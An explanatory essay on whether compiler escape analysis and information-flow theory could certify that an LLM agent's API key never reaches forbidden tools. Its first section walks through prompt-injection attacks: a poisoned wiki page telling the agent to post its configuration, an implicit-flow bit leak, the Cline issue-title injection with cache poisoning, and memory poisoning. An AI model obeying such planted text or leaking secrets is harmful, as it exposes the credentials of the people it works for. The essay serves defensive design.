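# Can Escape Analysis Show That an LLM Agent's Secrets Never Reach Its Tools?

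## How an agent handles a secret and where the secret can leave

A language-model agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model produces text, some of which specifies an action such as reading a file or sending an email. The software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model. Companies use agents to write code, sort email and run deployments. Much of that work requires a secret, such as an API key (a password that one program presents to another), a customer record or a private message. Whoever gives an agent a secret would like some assurance about where it can end up.

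The usual defences are to train a model to resist manipulation or to filter its inputs and outputs. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that these may catch an attack but can't guarantee that a secret won't leak. Compilers can give guarantees about a similar problem through escape analysis, which proves that a reference to an object never leaves the procedure or thread that created it. No published system appears to apply escape analysis to agents under that name, though several use closely related methods. Whether such an analysis could certify that an agent's key never reaches a forbidden tool depends first on how the key moves through the agent.

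### The loop

An agent has two parts, the model and the host program, which is the ordinary code around the model. They take turns:

1. The host program assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model receives. At the start this holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool.
2. The model produces text. This is either an answer in plain language or a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments in a format that the host program can parse.
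3. If the text is a tool call, the host program runs the function or refuses to. The model cannot run anything itself.
4. The host program appends the call and its result to the context and goes back to step 2. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a call.

Before every turn, the host program converts the whole conversation into a single string and passes it to the model. A key that arrives on the second turn is therefore in the input on every later turn unless the host program removes it.

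Costa and colleagues write the model and the tools as two functions:

M : Msg* × F* → ToolCall F str* | Assistant str

f : D × str* → D × str

The model M takes a list of messages and a list of tools, and returns either a tool call with text arguments or an answer. A tool f takes the state D of the outside world (files, databases, mailboxes) along with its arguments, and returns a new state and some text. Most of the difficulty follows from these definitions. The type of M doesn't tie an argument to any particular message, so every argument may depend on anything in the context. A tool can also change the world in ways that other people can see, even if it seems only to read. In an example from the same paper, a search of the public web may update a website's visitor statistics.

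### An agent that investigates a failed deployment

Suppose a user asks an agent why last night's deployment failed. The agent has five tools.

| Tool | What it does | May it receive the key? |
|---|---|---|
| read_config | Returns the deployment settings, including an API key | It takes no input |
| fetch_page | Downloads the web page at a given address | No |
| deploy | Sends a build to the hosting company, with the key | Yes |
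| post_comment | Publishes a comment on the project's public issue page | No |
| ask_helper | Sends text to another agent and returns its reply | No |

The key may go to deploy and nowhere else. The agent's final answer to the user counts as somewhere else.

In a harmless run, the model first calls read_config, and the host program appends the result to the context. The result contains a region, a runtime version, a timeout and the key. The model then calls deploy, with the key among the arguments, to reproduce the failure, and the hosting company's server returns an error code. The model calls fetch_page to get the documentation on that code, which says that the company has withdrawn the old runtime version. It then calls post_comment to report the outdated version on the issue page and gives the user the same explanation.

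The run was harmless because the model sent the key only to deploy. But the key was also in the context when the model wrote the web address, the comment and the final answer. The model could have copied the key into any of them, and nothing in the host program would have prevented it.

Now suppose the documentation is a wiki, and someone has added a paragraph to the page. It says that support staff cannot help without the full configuration, and that any assistant reading the page should post the configuration as a comment before going on. The host program appends the page to the context as it would any other page. The model then outputs a call to post_comment with the whole configuration as its text. The host program runs the call, which makes the key public.

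In a prompt injection, the model obeys text in a web page, file or tool result as if it were an instruction. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, call this form indirect, because the attacker never talks to the agent and only alters something the agent will later read. Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents*, attributes the weakness to the lack of a firm separation between instructions and data in what a model reads, and compares it to SQL injection, in which a database runs user input as a command. In Meijer's example, an agent can fetch and send email, and a message in the inbox tells it to send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address without telling the user. The user, who had asked for a summary, receives one with no sign that another was sent elsewhere.

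A secret can also leak without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that models misread requests and make unnecessary calls even when all their data is trustworthy. A model could paste the configuration into its comment unprompted, in an attempt to be thorough. Ordinary tools are enough to cause large-scale damage. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that coding agents had posted internal images, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations.

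### Sources and sinks

A source is a place where secret data enters the system, and a sink is a place where data leaves it. In the deployment example, the source is the key field in the result of read_config. Other agents have other sources. A developer may write a password into the standing instructions, a user may paste one into a request, or a file that the agent opens for an unrelated reason may contain one.

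Tool arguments are the most obvious sinks, including those of tools that only fetch things. If the model puts the key in the URL it passes to fetch_page, the website's owner can read it in the server logs. If the model puts the key in an argument to ask_helper, the key enters the context of a second agent, which may have its own tools and a host program that someone else wrote.

The agent's final answer is also a sink, and whether that matters depends on who reads it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud machine behind a login page, which a flaw silently disabled. An attacker found the site and prompted an agent directly to reveal its API key, without needing to hide an instruction in a web page. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits.

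Stored memory and logs are easier to overlook. Some agents keep notes between sessions, so a key in those notes carries over into later runs, perhaps for a different user. Attackers can also write to such memory. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted poisoned memory among four ways research teams broke agents within ten days in July 2026. Meijer describes logging an agent's actions for later audit as a basic safeguard. In the deployment example, a log of every tool call would contain the key even after the harmless run, because the permitted call to deploy had the key in its arguments.

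A rule about secrets has to connect sources to sinks. Meijer's rule for the email agent forbids any flow from the result of the fetching tool to the body of a message to someone outside the company. Such rules can also be written with labels, which are marks on data that record who may read it or how far it is trusted. The simplest scheme of Costa and colleagues has two confidentiality labels, public and secret. A finer scheme labels each document with a list of permitted readers, and when the agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result.

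An explicit flow copies secret data, or something computed from it, into an output, as when the configuration appears in the comment. An implicit flow reveals information about a secret through the agent's choice of action. For example, the wiki page might ask the agent to post "thanks" if the key begins with a digit and to post nothing otherwise. Anyone watching the issue page can then learn whether the key begins with a digit, even though the word "thanks" contains no part of the key.

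### The theft of Cline's publishing token

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with several million installations. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an agent to sort bug reports filed on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by filing a report, and the agent's tools included a command line. The host program pasted the title of each report straight into the model's context.

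The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). In a copy of the repository, he filed a report and used its title to tell the agent to install a "helper" package first. The model issued the install command in every test. Such a package can carry a script that runs during installation, before the model can inspect it. The sample script in the write-up sends the agent's own API key to an outside server.

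The tokens Cline uses to publish its software were in a separate automated job that ran each night. But that job and the agent's job shared a cache, a store of files kept to save time. An attacker who could run commands through the agent could flood the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, replace them with altered ones, and wait for the nightly job to load them. The altered files would then run in the job that held the publishing tokens and could send the tokens out.

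Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026, got no reply from the maintainers, and published it on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. On 17 February someone used the token it should have deleted to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. The only change was a script that installed another, legitimate program, so the harm was small.

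Someone stole the publishing token, but how they got in is uncertain. adnanthekhan found signs of cache tampering from around the start of February and considered the agent the most obvious entry point, but could not confirm it. If the thief did get in through the agent, the token never entered the model's context. The tool call that began the theft would have been an install command with no secret in it, so a checker that only searched tool arguments for the token would have let it through.

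### Before the run or during it

Static checking examines a program before it runs and aims to cover every possible run. Run-time checking monitors a run as it happens and can stop it at a forbidden step. For the deployment agent, a run-time check might compare the text of each comment with the key just before the host program posts it. This catches an exact copy of the key, but it misses the key if the model has written it backwards, and it gives no assurance about later runs.

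An analysis is sound if it never reports "no leak" when a leak of the kind it covers is possible. Testing does not meet this standard, even after a thousand clean runs, because the next web page may contain something new. Sound analyses usually over-approximate, which means that they count every behaviour that might occur, including some that never will. This keeps them from missing a leak but causes false alarms. For example, an analysis of the deployment agent could assume that once read_config has returned, everything the model writes may contain the key. It would then reject both the run with the poisoned wiki page and the harmless run.

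To do better, an analysis needs to know more about what happens between the arrival of the key and the next tool call. Cut down to its core, the host program looks like this:

```
context = context + read_config()
output  = model(context)
result  = run(output.tool, output.arguments)
context = context + result
```

An analyser can follow the key through the top line by reading the code. The next line passes the key to the model, which has no readable branch linking a request on a web page to a call to post_comment. The line after that runs whatever call the model outputs. Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group, argues that because an agent may use any combination of its tools at run time, an analysis has to consider all of the combinations. With five tools there are only 32. The arguments are harder to analyse because they can be any text. The order of the calls is also harder, because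 the model chooses each call after processing the previous tool's result. An analyser can examine the host program's code, but the model chooses the next call, so the analysis needs an assumption about that choice that is safe to make.

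## How a compiler proves that a reference never leaves its scope

For decades, compiler writers have dealt with a related problem. A compiler often has to determine what may happen to an object after the program passes it to code the compiler has not examined, and a wrong assumption can make the program crash. Escape analysis is one way to determine this safely. It is meant to make programs faster rather than secure. Two influential escape analysis algorithms, both for Java, appeared in 1999.

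### Stack allocation and locks

A Java program creates an object with the keyword new and works with it through a reference, a value that represents the object's location in memory. Several variables can hold references to the same object. Java keeps objects in a shared area of memory, the heap, where a garbage collector periodically finds and frees objects that no reference leads to. This is convenient but takes time.

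Allocating an object on the stack takes less work than allocating it on the heap. Each call to a method (Java's word for a function) gets its own block of stack memory, which is freed when the method returns. An object can go there only if no reference to it survives the call, because a surviving reference would point to memory that the program has since reused.

Locks also take time. Every Java object has a lock, which a thread (one of several sequences of instructions that a program runs at once) can hold to keep other threads away while it changes the object. If only one thread can ever reach the object, the locking is unnecessary. Whaley and Rinard, in *Compositional Pointer and Escape Analysis for Java Programs*, give the example of a server that records its clients' addresses in a Vector, a standard Java list that locks itself at every operation. Only one thread uses this list, so a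 compiler that can prove this may remove the locking.

### Two kinds of escape and three states

*Escape Analysis for Java* (Choi, Gupta and colleagues, 1999) defines escape for both purposes. Let O be an object, M a single method call, and T a thread.

Escapes(O, M) holds if the lifetime of O may exceed the lifetime of M.

Escapes(O, T) holds if another thread T′ ≠ T may access O.

Because of the word "may", an object counts as escaping unless the compiler can rule it out. An object that does not escape its method also does not escape its thread. To ensure this, Choi and colleagues treat every object that a newly started thread can reach as escaping the method that started the thread, since the thread may still be running after the method returns.

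The compiler gives each object one of three states:

- NoEscape: the object does not outlive the method that created it.
- ArgEscape: the object leaves the method through an argument or the return value, but stays within its thread.
- GlobalEscape: the object may be reachable from anywhere in the program.

These states form a lattice, which is an ordered set with a rule for combining any two members. The order is GlobalEscape < ArgEscape < NoEscape, and combining two states gives the lower one. If an object is NoEscape in one part of the program and GlobalEscape in another, its combined state is GlobalEscape.

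### The connection graph

To find the states, the compiler builds a connection graph, which records the objects each reference may lead to. A running program may create millions of objects, so the graph has one node for each `new` statement, representing all the objects that statement creates. The graph also has nodes for variables, for the fields inside objects, and for static fields, which are variables that belong to the program as a whole.

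Three kinds of edge connect the nodes. A points-to edge runs from a reference to an object it may refer to. A field edge runs from an object to one of its fields. A deferred edge runs from one reference to another and means that the first points to whatever the second points to, so the compiler doesn't have to work out the target immediately.

Only four forms of statement matter. The compiler first breaks up longer expressions, such as a.b.c.d, into these.

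| Statement | Effect in the program | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| x = new T() | Creates an object | Adds a points-to edge from x to the object |
| x = y | Copies a reference | Adds a deferred edge from x to y |
| x.f = y | Stores a reference in a field | For each object x may point to, adds a deferred edge from its field f to y |
| x = y.f | Reads a reference from a field | For each object y may point to, adds a deferred edge from x to its field f |

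When a statement assigns a new value to the variable x, the compiler removes the old edges from x. Other references may have deferred edges to x and should keep its old target, so the compiler first redirects those edges to wherever x led. Choi and colleagues call this operation ByPass(x). A store into a field removes no edges, because one node may stand for many objects, and overwriting the field of one object leaves the others unchanged.

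### An example by hand

The following method takes a box from its caller, creates four more, and stores some of them where other code can access them.

```
class Box { Box item; }
static Box shared;

static void fill(Box out) {
 1    Box p = new Box();
 2    Box q = new Box();
 3    Box r = new Box();
 4    Box s = new Box();
 5    Box t = p;
 6    t.item = q;
 7    Box u = p.item;
 8    out.item = u;
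 9    r.item = s;
10    shared = r;
}
```

Here, O1, O2, O3 and O4 are the objects from the first four lines. At the start, the graph has a `GlobalEscape` node for the static field `shared` and an `ArgEscape` node for the caller's argument. A deferred edge runs from the variable `out` to the argument. Everything the compiler adds later starts as `NoEscape`.

- Lines 1 to 4 add points-to edges from p to O1, q to O2, r to O3 and s to O4.
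- Line 5 adds a deferred edge from t to p.
- Line 6 stores into a field of whatever t points to. The edges from t lead through p to O1, so the compiler adds a deferred edge from O1's item field to q.
- Line 7 adds a deferred edge from u to O1's item field.
- Line 8 stores into a field of whatever out points to. The graph has no object there, because the caller created it. The compiler adds a phantom object P as a placeholder, with a points-to edge from the argument to P and a deferred edge from P's item field to u.
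- Line 9 adds a deferred edge from O3's item field to s.
- Line 10 adds a deferred edge from shared to r.

The compiler then replaces the deferred edges with points-to edges to the objects at the end of each chain. The item fields of O1 and P now both point to O2, O3's item field points to O4, and shared points to O3.

The compiler then runs a reachability test. It starts from every GlobalEscape node, follows all the edges forward, and marks every node it reaches as GlobalEscape. It then repeats this from the ArgEscape nodes, marking each node it reaches as ArgEscape unless that node is already GlobalEscape. Objects that neither pass reaches stay NoEscape.

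| Object | Route from outside the method | State | What the compiler may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | None | NoEscape | Put it on the stack and remove its locking |
| O2 | Argument, P, item | ArgEscape | Remove its locking, if no caller shares it with another thread |
| O3 | shared | GlobalEscape | Nothing |
| O4 | shared, O3, item | GlobalEscape | Nothing |

O4 escapes even though no line copies s to an outside location, because line 9 puts it inside O3 and line 10 makes O3 public. O1 is safe even though it holds a reference to O2, which escapes. Edges run in one direction, so code that has a reference to O2 cannot use it to reach O1.

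### Method summaries

A large program may call fill from hundreds of places, and it would be slow to go through its ten lines each time. The compiler instead analyses each method once, beginning with methods that call no others and working up towards their callers. When it finishes a method, it keeps only the part of the graph that the two sweeps reached. This is the method's summary. For fill, it contains the argument, P, P's item field and O2, with one further node standing for everything that escaped globally. (Capture checking, a related technique, records comparable facts in a function's type.)

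Suppose another method creates a box m and calls fill(m). The compiler matches the argument in the summary with m, so P stands for m's box. It then adds an edge from that box's item field to O2. If the caller does nothing more with m, O2 does not escape the caller. Whaley and Rinard describe such an object as recaptured by the caller, and their compiler can generate a special version of fill that puts O2 on the caller's stack.

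Suppose that a different caller stores m in a static field. O2 then escapes its thread too. Choi and colleagues do not generate special versions of methods, so one such caller puts O2 in GlobalEscape for all callers. The compiler finds these cases with an extra pass from callers down to the methods they call, which *Stack Allocation and Synchronization Optimizations for Java Using Escape Analysis* (Choi, Gupta and colleagues, 2002) describes in detail. Without this pass, the compiler would have to assume that every ArgEscape object might be shared between threads.

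The same summary works for every caller, even one that passes the same object as two arguments. In that case, the summary has two phantom objects for one real object. An analysis that checks whether two names refer to the same object could not rely on this summary. Escape analysis can, because it only needs to know which objects are reachable from outside, and the graph still contains the paths to them.

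In Java, the compiler sometimes cannot tell which method the call z.bar(x) will run, because that depends on the class of z, which may be unknown until run time. It then combines the summaries of all the methods the call could run. *CoSSJIT* (Anand, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two candidate methods, one that stores its argument in a static field and one that does not let it escape. The compiler treats the argument as escaping, however rarely the program runs the method that stores it. An agent's host program makes a similar call when it runs whichever tool the model has named.

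Methods that call themselves, directly or through other methods, need repeated passes until the graphs stop changing. Choi and colleagues limit the number of passes. If the graphs are still changing at the limit, the compiler marks the arguments and return values of those methods as GlobalEscape.

The 2002 report includes a proof that the algorithm is correct, but the algorithm has a flaw. Lang and Stilkerich found the flaw while building a Java compiler for small devices, and describe it in *Design and Implementation of an Escape Analysis* (2020). In their example, a method creates two objects and passes both to a second method, which returns one of them at random. The first method then returns that object to its own caller. Either object may outlive the method that created it, yet the published rules allow both to be allocated on the stack.

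The mistake was in how the compiler copied a summary into the caller's graph. It copied only points-to edges that began at a field of an object. A return value is not a field, so the compiler lost the link between the return value and the two arguments. A sound analysis is supposed to exclude this kind of error, but a published proof had not prevented it. Lang and Stilkerich repaired the rule by also copying edges that begin at a return value.

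### Code that the compiler has not analysed

Summaries are of no use for a method whose code the compiler does not have. The method may be in a part of the program that has not loaded yet, or in another language. Whaley and Rinard designed their algorithm for incomplete programs. In their scheme, an object escapes directly in any of these situations:

- The current method received a reference to it as an argument.
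- The program wrote a reference to it into a static field.
- The program passed a reference to it to another method, and the compiler has no information about what that method did with it.
- The object is itself a thread.

Any object that the program can reach from one of these has escaped too. Whaley and Rinard call the remaining objects captured.

The rule for unanalysed methods takes one line of mathematics. For each object node n, let e(n) be the set of unanalysed calls that may have received a reference to it. When the compiler skips a call m, it updates the set:

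e′(n) = e(n) ∪ {m} if an argument of m may point to n, and e′(n) = e(n) otherwise.

A node with a non-empty set has escaped. If the code of fill were missing, the call fill(m) would make m's box escape, along with every object reachable from it. The compiler also treats whatever such a call returns as an unknown object from outside. This is the obvious way to treat the call to the model in an agent's host program.

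This strict rule applies only to objects that the unknown code can reach. If the caller had created another box and never passed it anywhere, that box would still be captured, whatever fill did, because ordinary Java code cannot make up a reference to an object it has not been given. Where a program can make up references, the analysis has to assume that the objects they point to escape. *Escape Analysis* (Kozlov, 2009), a note on the compiler in HotSpot, a widely used system for running Java programs, lists "unsafe" operations that make references by other means and puts whatever they produce in GlobalEscape.

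If the result is too imprecise, the compiler can analyse some of the methods it skipped and replace the blanket assumption about them with their summaries. In their 2002 report, Choi and colleagues also outline a less conservative rule based on Java's types, which they had not yet implemented. An unknown method can store one object inside another only if the second has a field of a suitable type, so the compiler can rule out all other stores.

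A reference can leave its scope in ways that are easy to miss, even when all the code is available. A Java method can stop by throwing an exception, which is an object that some distant part of the program may catch. A class can also define a finalizer, a method that runs just before the garbage collector frees an object and may store a new reference to it. In their 2002 report, Choi and colleagues classified thrown objects as GlobalEscape, along with objects whose class has a finalizer that uses them. Omitting either case would have made the analysis unsound.

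### The order of statements and the choice of branch

Analyses differ in how much they take into account about the way a program runs. A flow-insensitive analysis ignores the order of statements. A flow-sensitive one follows it. The difference shows in three lines:

```
x = new Box();     // object A
shared = x;
x = new Box();     // object B
```

Only A escapes, because x still referred to A when the program copied it into shared. A flow-sensitive analysis finds this by using ByPass to connect shared directly to A before the program points x to B. A flow-insensitive analysis never removes an edge, so it finds that x may point to A or B and that shared may point to anything x may point to. It therefore reports that both A and B escape.

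Both answers are sound, and the second takes less computation. Choi and colleagues tried both versions on ten programs and found little difference in how many objects they could put on the stack. According to Kozlov, HotSpot's C2 compiler uses the flow-insensitive version. If an object does not escape, C2 may remove it and keep the contents of its fields in local variables, but it does not put objects on the stack.

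A path-sensitive analysis also tracks which branches the program took. Choi and colleagues' algorithm does not do this, even in its flow-sensitive version. Where two branches of an if statement rejoin, it takes the union of their graphs. An object that escapes on one branch therefore counts as escaping, even if the program rarely takes that branch.

Stadler, Würthinger and Mössenböck (2014), in *Partial Escape Analysis and Scalar Replacement for Java*, deal with this case. Their example is a method that keeps the most recent result in a cache. In simplified form:

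```
lookup(id):
    k = new Key(id)
    if k matches lastKey:
        return lastValue
    else:
        lastKey = k
        lastValue = compute(id)
        return lastValue
```

The code stores a reference to k in the static field lastKey only on a cache miss. In partial escape analysis, the compiler starts by treating k as virtual, which means it allocates no memory for k and only records what k's fields would contain. At the if statement, the compiler copies this record to both branches.

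On the branch where the keys match, nothing requires k to exist as an object, so the compiled program never creates it there. On the other branch, the assignment to lastKey lets k escape, so the compiler inserts code at that point to create the object and fill in its fields from the record. Stadler and colleagues call this step materialization. The program now creates a Key only when it needs to update the cache, and never creates more Keys than before. On standard benchmarks, the method reduced the memory that programs allocated by up to 58.5% and made the programs up to 33% faster.

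This is path-sensitivity of a limited sort. The compiler keeps separate records for the two branches only until they rejoin, when it has to merge them into one. Suppose k is a box that the program has already created:

```
if (verbose)  x = k;  else  x = new Box();
if (!verbose) shared = x;
```

If verbose does not change between the two lines, k can never reach shared, because the second line stores x only when x is the other box. An analysis that merges its records after the first line finds that x may be either box, so it concludes that k may escape. A fully path-sensitive analysis would track which branch led to which value. But the number of paths can double with every if statement, so ten in a row may give 1,024 paths, and a loop may add paths without limit.

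Lang and Stilkerich point out that partial escape analysis improves a program's average performance but not its worst case, unless the program never takes the branch where the object escapes. A security guarantee must hold in the worst case. If k were a secret and lastKey a public place, keeping k private on the more common branch would not be enough. The analysis would still be useful for finding the statement where k escapes, since a run-time check would have to go there.

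### Measured results

The two 1999 papers measured how many objects and lock operations their compilers could deal with while real programs ran.

| | Choi and colleagues | Whaley and Rinard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 10 | 4 |
| Objects that could go on the stack | Median 19%; over 70% in three programs | 22% to 95% |
| Lock operations removed | 11% to 92%; median 51% | 24% to 67% |

The programs that Choi and colleagues tested ran 2% to 23% faster, with a median of 7%. Most of the gain came from removing locks.

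Choi and colleagues counted only objects that a program's own code created, not those created by Java's libraries. In one of their programs, jacorb, that was only about 103,000 of about 48 million objects. Whaley and Rinard ran their tests on a system that did not yet support stack allocation, so their figures for objects show how many their compiler had cleared for the stack. Neither paper separates objects that really escaped from safe objects that the analysis could not clear, so the median of 19% does not show how many of the other 81% were false alarms.

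### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm does little harm in a compiler. The object stays on the heap and keeps its lock, as it would have without the analysis, and the program gives the same results slightly more slowly. Anand and colleagues note that compilers that work while a program is running often use imprecise analyses and miss chances to optimise, because time spent on analysis delays the program. The opposite mistake is serious, because if the compiler wrongly clears an object for the stack, the program may later read memory that holds something else. Compiler writers can therefore treat every doubtful object as escaping and still produce a useful analysis, even if it clears only a fifth of the objects.

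In a security check, a false alarm stops someone's work. If a checker wrongly reports that a comment may contain the deployment agent's key, the host program has to refuse the comment or ask a person to approve it. If the checker cleared only a fifth of the agent's calls, that person would have to review the rest. People asked to approve so many harmless calls may well stop reading them or turn the checker off. An agent's checker therefore has to be as sound as a compiler's analysis and much more precise.

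Compilers can also recover from wrongly predicting that an object won't escape, but the same method wouldn't protect an agent's secrets. Anand and colleagues let a compiler put an object on the stack when it escapes only on a branch that the program has rarely taken so far. If the program does take that branch, a run-time check catches the object, copies it to the heap and updates the references to it. Their system put 5.7 times as many objects on the stack this way as the standard version of the same compiler. Moving the object to the heap makes its escape harmless, but an API key does harm by escaping at all, so a run-time check would have to block the tool call.

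## Why a secret is harder to confine than a reference

Escape analysis is possible because a program has few ways to move a reference. In the Java analysis, only four forms of statement mattered, and code that had not received a reference could not make one up. An API key, however, is a string of characters, and anyone who knows the characters can use it. A model can copy the key, write it backwards, send half of it today and half tomorrow, or give hints from which a reader can work it out, all without moving a reference.

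A short Java method shows the gap:

```
static int published;

static void post(int key) {
    Holder h = new Holder();
    h.value = key;
    published = h.value + 1;
}
```

A compiler would correctly classify the `Holder` object as `NoEscape`, because no reference to it leaves the method. But escape analysis tracks the object and not the number inside it, so it doesn't detect that anyone who reads `published` can subtract 1 to get the key.

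### A pointer's address and the right to use it

In lower-level languages, a pointer is also a number that a program can inspect, so compilers for these languages have a version of the same problem. LLVM is a set of compiler components that many languages share, including C and Rust. Its reference manual defines when a function "captures" a pointer it receives. Popov (2025), in *[IR] Introduce captures attribute* divided this idea into address and provenance. The address is the pointer's numerical value, and a function captures it by keeping or revealing any information about it, even that it differs from one particular value. The provenance is the ability to read or write memory through the pointer after the function returns.

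| What the function does with a pointer | Captures the address? | Captures the provenance? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores it in a global variable | Yes | Yes |
| Compares it with a known pointer and returns the answer | Yes | No |
| Ends the program if it equals a known pointer | Yes | No |
| Reads the memory it points to | No | No |

The proposal behind the change, *[RFC] Improvements to capture tracking*, equates capturing only a pointer's address with not escaping. A program can hold the exact address without the right to use the pointer. According to LLVM's *[CaptureTracking] Handle ptrtoaddr*, the ptrtoaddr instruction turns a pointer into a number and captures only the address, whereas the older ptrtoint also captures the provenance.

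An API key has no such division, because anyone who knows its characters can use it. An analysis for keys must therefore handle the equivalent of address capture, where a single comparison counts as a leak. It must also cover the last row of the table, because a key is stored as the content of memory, and LLVM's definition doesn't limit what a function does with content it has read.

Address capture is easy to miss. LLVM used to assume that a call captures nothing if it only reads memory, throws no exceptions and always returns. LLVM's *[CaptureTracking] Fix handling for non-returning read-only calls* corrected this, because such a function could still trigger undefined behaviour (an error after which the program may do anything) for only some addresses. The function's behaviour may therefore depend on the address even if it never stores it.

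### Denning's lattice

Computer scientists had a theory of information flow long before these changes to LLVM. In 1976, Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, described a system by five components:

FM = ⟨N, P, SC, ⊕, →⟩

N is the set of objects that hold information, such as files and variables. P is the set of processes that move information. SC is a set of security classes, and every object belongs to one. A → B means that information of class A may flow into an object of class B. The operator ⊕ gives the class of anything a program computes from two operands.

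For any function f, the value f(a, b) has the class class(a) ⊕ class(b). A reversed key, an encrypted key, half a key and any other disguised form of the key therefore all have the same class as the key. The drawback is that the length of the key, and even the fact that a key exists, also get that class.

Denning derived the rest of the structure by requiring the flow rules to be consistent. If a program may run b := a and then c := b, it must also be allowed to run c := a, since the first two assignments already copy a into c. Likewise, if a and b may each flow into c, anything computed from both may flow there. Together with a finite set of classes and a lowest class, these conditions make the classes a lattice. The smallest useful lattice has two classes, public (L) and secret (H), and permits every flow except H → L. In the deployment example, the key is in H and the public issue page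 is in L.

Denning also separated explicit flows from implicit ones, using an example like this:

```
b := 1
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

If b is still 1 at the end, then a was not 0. An observer learns this from an assignment that the program did not execute, so a log of everything a program did may not show every flow.

One remedy, which Denning credits to Fenton, assigns a class to the program's current position. When the program enters a branch that depends on a secret, its position becomes secret, and the machine blocks any write to a public object until the program leaves the branch and its position returns to its old class. An agent's loop has no comparable exit, because the key stays in the context and every later choice may depend on it.

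### Certifying a program before it runs

*Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) shows how a compiler can check a program against the lattice. The programmer declares the class of each variable, and the compiler applies a rule to each statement.

| Statement | What the compiler checks |
|---|---|
| y := f(x₁, …, xₘ) | class(x₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(xₘ) → class(y) |
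| if e then S₁ else S₂ | class(e) → the class of every variable that S₁ or S₂ changes |
| while e do S | class(e) → the class of every variable that S changes |
| S₁; S₂ | Each statement passes its own check |

Suppose the wiki page in the deployment example asks the agent to post "looks fine" if the first bit of the key is 0, and "looks wrong" if it is 1. Written as an ordinary program, with key and bit secret and comment public, the agent's behaviour is:

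```
1   bit := first_bit(key)
2   comment := "looks fine"
3   if bit = 1 then
4       comment := "looks wrong"
5   output comment to issue_page
```

Line 1 passes because it moves secret data into a secret variable. Lines 2 and 4 pass because they copy constants, which belong to the lowest class, and line 5 passes because it sends a public variable to a public place. Line 3 fails because its condition is secret and the branch changes a public variable. The compiler therefore rejects the program, even though no statement copies any part of the key into the comment.

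Denning and Denning prove, by induction on the number of statements, that a program passes only if it is secure. Some secure programs fail. An exact test is impossible in general, because it would have to determine whether an arbitrary computation ever stops. The compiler therefore considers every flow that the text of the program specifies, including those that can never occur. For example, it counts a flow from z to y in this line:

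```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

Denning and Denning put constants in the lowest security class because copying an ordinary constant such as 99 reveals nothing about any other object. But if a developer types an API key into an agent's standing instructions, the key is a constant in the program, and their rules would treat it as public unless the developer declared otherwise.

A more serious obstacle is that the compiler needs to read the choice on line 3, but an agent makes that choice inside the model. The check can treat the model as one large function whose output has the combined class of everything in the context, but then it raises the false alarm on the harmless run again.

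### Noninterference

Certification is a procedure, and it needs a definition of what it is supposed to guarantee. The usual one is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that changing the secret changes nothing an outsider can observe. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, give a version for simple programs. A memory m assigns a value to each variable, and m₁ =L m₂ means that two memories agree on every public variable. If (c, m) ⇓ ℓ means that program c, started from memory m, finishes with the output ℓ, then c satisfies noninterference when, for all m₁ and m₂:

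m₁ =L m₂ and (c, m₁) ⇓ ℓ₁ and (c, m₂) ⇓ ℓ₂ together imply ℓ₁ = ℓ₂

The five-line program violates this because two memories that differ only in the first bit of the key lead to different results, "looks fine" and "looks wrong".

A single run can prove that an object escaped, if some code uses a reference to the object after the method that created it has returned. The compiler considers all possible runs, but it could check each one separately. A run that posts "looks fine" can't show by itself whether the key leaked, because a program that always posts "looks fine" would produce the same run. Detecting the leak requires comparing that run with one that had a different key. The requirement that the key not leak therefore applies to sets of runs, and Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty.

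A run-time monitor observes only one run, so it cannot test for noninterference directly. It can only enforce a stricter rule that implies noninterference, as Fenton's machine does. Testers can run an agent twice with different keys and compare the results, but a model's output is usually partly random, so two runs may differ even with the same key. Testers would have to compare how often each output occurs over many runs.

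### Explicit secrecy

Many practical security tools use taint tracking rather than attempting noninterference. Taint tracking marks secret data and copies the mark to anything the program computes from that data, but it ignores branches. Schoepe and colleagues defined what such a tool guarantees. Their definition, explicit secrecy, keeps a run's assignments and outputs but discards its branch decisions. Whether the run satisfies the definition depends on what those steps would have output if the secret had been different.

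Let f be the function that these steps compute, from a starting state to a final state and a list of outputs, and write out(f(s)) for the outputs. After seeing the outputs from a starting state s₀, an observer who knows the steps cannot rule out any state in the set

K(s₀, f) = { s : s =L s₀ and out(f(s)) = out(f(s₀)) }

The program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for the f of every run and for every s₀,

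K(s₀, f) = { s : s =L s₀ }

In other words, the outputs rule out no value of the secret. (The full definition also excludes impossible starting states, which matters for machine code.)

When the first bit of the key is 0, the remaining steps of the five-line program compute the bit, set the comment to "looks fine" and post it. The same steps would post "looks fine" with any other key. When the bit is 1, the remaining steps post "looks wrong" whatever the key. The program therefore satisfies explicit secrecy, although it violates noninterference and reveals the first bit of the key on every run. If line 4 were comment := key, the same steps would post different text for different keys, and the program would violate explicit secrecy too.

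Neither noninterference nor explicit secrecy implies the other. Suppose a program posts the key if the key is 0, and posts the number 0 otherwise. It always posts 0, so it satisfies noninterference. It violates explicit secrecy because, when the key is 0, it runs a step that posts the key, and that same step would reveal any other key if the program ran it with that key.

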